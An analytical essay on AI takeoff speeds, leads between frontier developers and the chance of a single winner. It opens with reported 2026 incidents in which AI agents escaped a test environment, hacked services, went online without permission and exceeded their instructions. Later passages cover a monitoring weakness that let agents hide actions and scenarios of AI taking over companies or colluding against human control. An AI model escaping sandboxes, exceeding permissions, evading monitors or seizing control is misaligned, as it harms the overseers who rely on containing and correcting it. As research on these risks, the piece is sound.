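Incidents in 2026 provide a first real test of the claim that early failures will make people more careful. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, along with four other services that OpenAI did not name. On 20 September, another OpenAI model connected to the internet without permission.

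*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes further incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, an AI evaluator, also said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. The Commission said that nobody had accessed non-public information, and the department found no sign of any effect on its website or databases.

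The July and 20 September incidents involved models that OpenAI was still developing, so they are weak evidence that selling AI to the public produces warnings. A laboratory with no customers could have had the same accidents if it had tested the same agents with the same precautions. The incidents are better evidence for the broader claim that weaker AI will fail in alarming ways before a takeoff.

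Some of the responses that followed changed what companies did, and others were only statements.

| Response | Did it change conduct? | Position by early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause after the July attack | Yes | Over |
| Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call to slow down, 12 September | Not visibly | METR finds Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier |
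| OpenAI's second pause, late September | Yes | Over; training resumed on 1 October |
| Agreement between the US and Chinese presidents to share information on AI dangers | Not visibly | US president opposed to slowing down |
| OpenAI's ban on internet access during frontier training | Yes | In force |
| Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic | Partly | Anthropic was bringing them in |

The first pause was partial, since smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Some kinds of training stopped for two weeks, and the largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The rewrite will matter only if it stops OpenAI from doing something the company would otherwise have done.

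Accounts of the second pause differ on what prompted it. Condon writes that OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing the incidents on government websites. The New Indian Express's *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* instead links it to the model that got online on 20 September, and says it lasted for the rest of the month. If OpenAI had made no progress for 14 days in the summer and 11 in September, it would have lost about 7% of a year. The loss could be larger because the biggest runs waited longer, or smaller because other work continued. OpenAI expects to pause again as other problems emerge.

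The ban on internet access may matter more than either pause because it has no fixed end. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that OpenAI adopted the ban after the series of incidents. Its frontier models now train on stored copies of web pages and simulated versions of the internet. OpenAI said it considered this the responsible approach given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Anthropic has also begun to restrict internet access for its newest models, according to The New Indian Express.

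These restrictions reduce what AI can reach during training, but they don't make the models less inclined to go beyond their instructions. They could also make future warnings rarer. An agent that misbehaves on a simulated internet harms nobody outside the company, so outsiders may hear about it only if the company notices the problem and reports it.

That makes monitoring inside the company more important, and it has not always been reliable. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards it was using, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes. This partly supports the critics who feared that companies would remove visible problems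 and leave hidden ones.

Amodei's essay asked developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among the call's supporters, and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump as opponents. Anthropic was speeding up at the time, but METR's study is not a fair test of whether the company followed Amodei's advice, because most of the progress it measured came before the essay. The study also ended less than seven weeks after the essay, when Anthropic was still finishing models it had begun earlier. Any slowdown would show up in the models Anthropic trains next.

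Bringing in outside evaluators is a more concrete commitment. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish describes them as separate from METR's study and part of Anthropic's "commitment to pacing the frontier". He also promises new safety and security measures. Evaluators inside the company could see failures that never reach the outside world, but they cannot warn the public if Anthropic redacts their findings, as it redacted much of METR's evidence.

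Governments have changed less than the companies. In September, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep AI safe. Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and intended to stay there.

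## Several developers at the frontier

The value of a lead over rivals depends on how fast AI is improving. At today's pace, a developer three months behind the leader sells slightly worse products. During a fast takeoff, that developer could have AI that roughly matches human researchers while the leader has AI that far surpasses them.

People who expect a takeoff to have several winners usually argue that the runners-up will have AI almost as good as the leader's. The runners-up could use it to fight back, so nobody would gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a wiki page of notes on the debate, tentatively attributes this reasoning to Christiano. The argument relies on many developers having improved AI in small steps beforehand. If a small team built a superintelligent system while everyone else's AI was still useless, nobody else would have anything to fight back with.

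*Paths to singleton*, an essay on whether a single agent will end up controlling everything, describes what might stop any one developer from getting far ahead. Developers might sell their improvements, or rent out AI that rivals use to make their own. Secrets might leak. Even without a leak, a follower who knows that something works may reproduce it faster than the leader can find the next advance. A single winner is more likely if each developer keeps most of its progress in-house, because the leader could then stop maximising its income and devote all its AI to improving itself.

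### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose a laboratory builds an AI that makes its research ten times as fast, and a rival on the same path builds an equivalent one three months later. After the first month, the leader has made ten months' worth of ordinary progress and the rival has made one, so the lead has grown from three months' worth to 12. By the time the rival has its own AI, the lead is 30 months' worth. The lead then stops growing because both are moving at the same speed, though the rival is still only three months behind by the calendar.

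According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At ten times that rate, it would rise by 35 points in three months. That is slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three years apart.

The table changes one assumption at a time and shows the position 12 months after the leader speeds up.

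| Assumption | How far behind the rival is | Ordinary progress this represents |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the same path | 3 months | 30 months |
| The rival has fewer chips and reaches only eight times the ordinary speed | 4.8 months | 48 months |
| The rival has more chips and reaches 12 times the ordinary speed | 1.2 months | 12 months |
| From the sixth month, the rival copies all the leader's discoveries a month late | 1 month | 10 months |
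| Both speed up tenfold on the same day | 9 days | 3 months |

The rival with more chips would overtake the leader after 18 months. Theft helps the rival less if the rival needs a long time to understand the stolen code, since each month of delay sets it back ten months of ordinary progress. But AI could help it understand the code faster.

The last row could describe a leader that sells its best model, so that the rival's researchers can use it immediately. If the leader keeps the model for internal use, the situation is closer to the first row, and its lead is ten times as large. In an autumn 2026 update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep frontier coding agents for three months. A rival denied the leader's model would lose less, because it would still have its own slightly older agents.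 The leader would also lose revenue by not selling the model.

If research keeps accelerating, the lead becomes even more valuable. In Christiano's illustration, the speed of research doubles after six months, then after another three, and so on. Suppose two developers follow this path three months apart. Nine months after the leader starts, its research is twice as fast as the rival's, and just over two months later it is eight times as fast. But if the leader then reaches some limit, the rival reaches it three months later. The leader's enormous advantage would therefore be brief, and a lot would depend on what it could do in that time.

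The leading developer might not be able to do much with its lead if the decisive technology is slow to build. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises JS Denain and Anson Ho's argument that predictions of automated research quickly leading to nanotechnology and extremely fast spacecraft often lack serious analysis of how hard such things are to build. If a new weapon took a year to manufacture, a rival three months behind would still have nine months to respond after working out the same design, before the first weapon was finished.

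### Kokotajlo's argument for a single winner

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even a continuous takeoff could leave one project able to take over the world. For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He put the chance of such an advantage at 30% or more. He worried mainly that an AI with the wrong goals, rather than the staff, would take over from inside the leading project.

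Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939 could probably have defeated the entire world of 1910. If so, a 30-year lead would have been enough to take over the world. If progress is ten times as fast, a three-year lead should be enough, and at 100 times the speed, a lead of less than four months should be.

Kokotajlo then explained that a project could keep its lead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined, because it can use everything others publish plus its own secrets. He did not expect leaks and spying to speed up nearly as much as research, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. He also thought investors or a parent company could support a project for about five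 years while it sold very little.

By this measure, a three-month lead equals two and a half years if progress is 10 times as fast and 25 years if it is 100 times as fast, which is still less than 30. Kokotajlo imagined the leading companies going quiet and a one-year lead shrinking to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. Those figures require progress to be 30 to 300 times as fast, since at 10 to 100 times, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. A lead of less than 30 years might also have been enough in the past, but his examples do not establish that.

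Critics objected that a project refusing to sell its technology will run short of money. Suppose investors give it $100 billion a year, while a rival earns $50 billion a year from its AI and triples that revenue annually. The rival will be earning $150 billion after one year and $450 billion after two. The project could avoid this shortfall by selling access to its AI without revealing how it works, or a government could tax the growing economy to pay for the project.

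Government support would also answer the objection that a company is much weaker than a country. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo pictured a company gaining control of the US government through lobbying, activism and some trickery rather than fighting the United States, probably after its own AI had taken over the company.

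Rivals could also form a coalition and stop sharing their research with the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends more on a few talented people talking to each other. He pointed out that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage, although more people might then have a say in how to use it.

Kokotajlo found the most serious problem himself. In his 2021 *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he admitted that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared two developers to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the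 gap in time shrinks dramatically.

He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been during the twentieth century. But he thought a company that did 30% of the most important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead.

One commenter asked whether a decisive advantage depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo replied that it might. In the table above, the leader does better by both measures when only its own research is sped up by AI. If both developers speed up together, the lead shrinks to nine days and is still worth only three months of ordinary progress. The choice of measure therefore matters less than how much of the acceleration the leader can keep to itself.

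### Does an explosion leave room for several winners?

One analysis of takeoff speeds describes three scenarios, which differ in what happens before and after AI does most AI research.

| Scenario | Before AI does most of the research | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeoff | AI does little that matters | Explosion |
| Gradual takeoff | AI changes the economy significantly | Explosion |
| Perennial slowness | AI changes the economy | No explosion, perhaps because chips are scarce |

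"Must AI Help Do AI Research Before a Fast Takeoff?" argues that multipolar outcomes come mostly from perennial slowness. In a sudden takeoff, the first developer to make the jump wins. In a gradual one, small differences in research ability compound until one developer is far ahead. The paper considers perennial slowness unlikely. Running AI takes little compute compared with training it, so developers could run huge numbers of AI researchers, which would find easy improvements that people had missed.

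If this is right, early AI help with research is very weak evidence of how many developers will end up with power. Both the sudden and the gradual takeoff end with one winner, even though AI does useful work beforehand only in the gradual one.

But the claim about compounding is too strong. If two developers are identical except that one started later, the time gap between them stays the same no matter how fast they accelerate. The leader pulls further ahead in time only if it gets more out of each stage than its rival, for example because it has more chips. Even permanently slow progress does not guarantee several winners, since one company could gradually buy most of the world's chips. Someone who replied to the analysis suggested that advanced AI systems might agree to delay further progress because they could not be sure of controlling their successors. Several systems could then survive,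 even if progress still looked explosive to humans.

Recent history also gives some support to people who expect several winners. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong notes that OpenAI had the best model and by far the most users in the summer of 2023. If these advantages had compounded, its programmers would have pulled further ahead, but they did not. This is good evidence against compounding through users and experience, but weaker evidence against compounding through automated research, because AI contributed so little to research in 2023.

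### How close the developers are

Epoch AI calculated how long each model had the highest score on its index. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen other models then took the lead by the end of June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for more than 98 days. Epoch AI counted a change of leader even when the scores differed only slightly, so some of these leads may really have lasted longer.

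A new leading model often comes from the same company as the old one. Epoch AI's scores suggest that OpenAI had the lead from August 2025 to June 2026 except for 23 days, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, was only 0.3 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, or about a week of progress at 14 points a year.

Other comparisons use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a proprietary model first reached each open model's score. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports on hacking tests run by the British government's AI Security Institute. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes a similar comparison using Epoch AI's index of hacking skills.

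| Models compared with the best proprietary or US models | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best US open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, hacking tests, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | The Decoder |
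| Best open-weight model, hacking index, autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The four-month average depends on a lenient test, in which Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up unless the proprietary model was significantly better. If the open model had to score higher, the lag would be six months. The average gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

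The gap between Chinese and US developers may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese developers could fall up to nine months behind. The United States has made it harder for them to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and US companies have improved their defences against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress comes from distillation.

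An average can also hide a large gap in a particular skill. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that in one test an open Chinese model found a common type of security flaw slightly better than Anthropic's coding assistant did. But a co-founder of the company that ran the test thought no open model was close to Claude Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks. If takeover depended on this skill, the average lag would understate the danger to rivals.

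These gaps are modest at today's pace. But if the leader's research became ten times as fast and its rivals stayed four months behind, those four months would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. Leading US companies are less than four months apart, so several of them could plausibly enter a takeoff within weeks of each other.

### Public models and internal ones

The gap that matters in a takeoff is between the best models that developers can use internally, and public scores reflect this gap imperfectly. Suppose one company finishes a model in January, uses it for its own research, and releases it in June. A rival finishes an equally good model in May and also releases it in June. The public models are equally good, but the first company had a four-month lead. METR's study found several unreleased models at Anthropic, so this is a practical problem.

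Public gaps can also be smaller than the real ones. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. A follower that relies on distilling the leader's public models may also stay three months behind while the leader keeps releasing them, then fall much further behind once the leader stops.

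But public gaps can also be larger than the real ones. Suppose instead that the first company finishes its model in January and releases it immediately. The rival finishes an equally good model in February but tests it for four months and releases it in June. The public gap is five months, but the real gap is one month. Public gaps also grow while a developer is between releases. When Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, Raschka put it 64 days behind. By 3 December the same model was 93 days behind, although Moonshot may have improved its internal models during those 29 days.

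Public scores therefore cannot show which leading company is a month or two ahead, although a lead that small could matter a great deal in a takeoff.

### Companies, copies and independent systems

Several companies may not have several independent AI systems, and the number of AI workers is an even worse guide to how many independent systems exist. If three companies each run a million copies of one model, there are three million workers but only three models. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its best one to three AIs. He thought this would amount to about ten minds deciding almost everything.

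*Paths to singleton* likewise assumes that agents with the same goals will coordinate well enough to count as one. Copies of a model might not always coordinate, since a bank and its customer could give their copies opposing instructions. But if the underlying model had the goal of seizing power, its use by thousands of separate firms would offer little protection.

Different models can also have the same faults, for example if one developer trained its model on another's outputs. The models might even cooperate against people. In a comment on his 2021 review, Kokotajlo described powerful AI systems forming a coalition to overturn human control. So even if competition stops any one company from dominating the others, AI systems could still be able to dominate everyone.

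### Are rivals a form of AI presence?

In the 2024 exchange on LessWrong, one participant counted comparable rivals as one of the ways AI would have mattered before a takeoff. It makes more sense to treat this as a separate condition. Five laboratories could reach human-level AI in the same month without anyone having used AI for research or anything else important. Conversely, a single company could have a monopoly on AI that does half of its research and runs much of the banking system.

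Useful AI and several developers at the frontier often occur together, because useful AI earns money, which attracts competitors. But rivals can resist a leader only if they have capable AI when the takeoff begins, enough chips to run it, and time to respond. Any useful work their AI did in the years before matters only if it helped them get these things.
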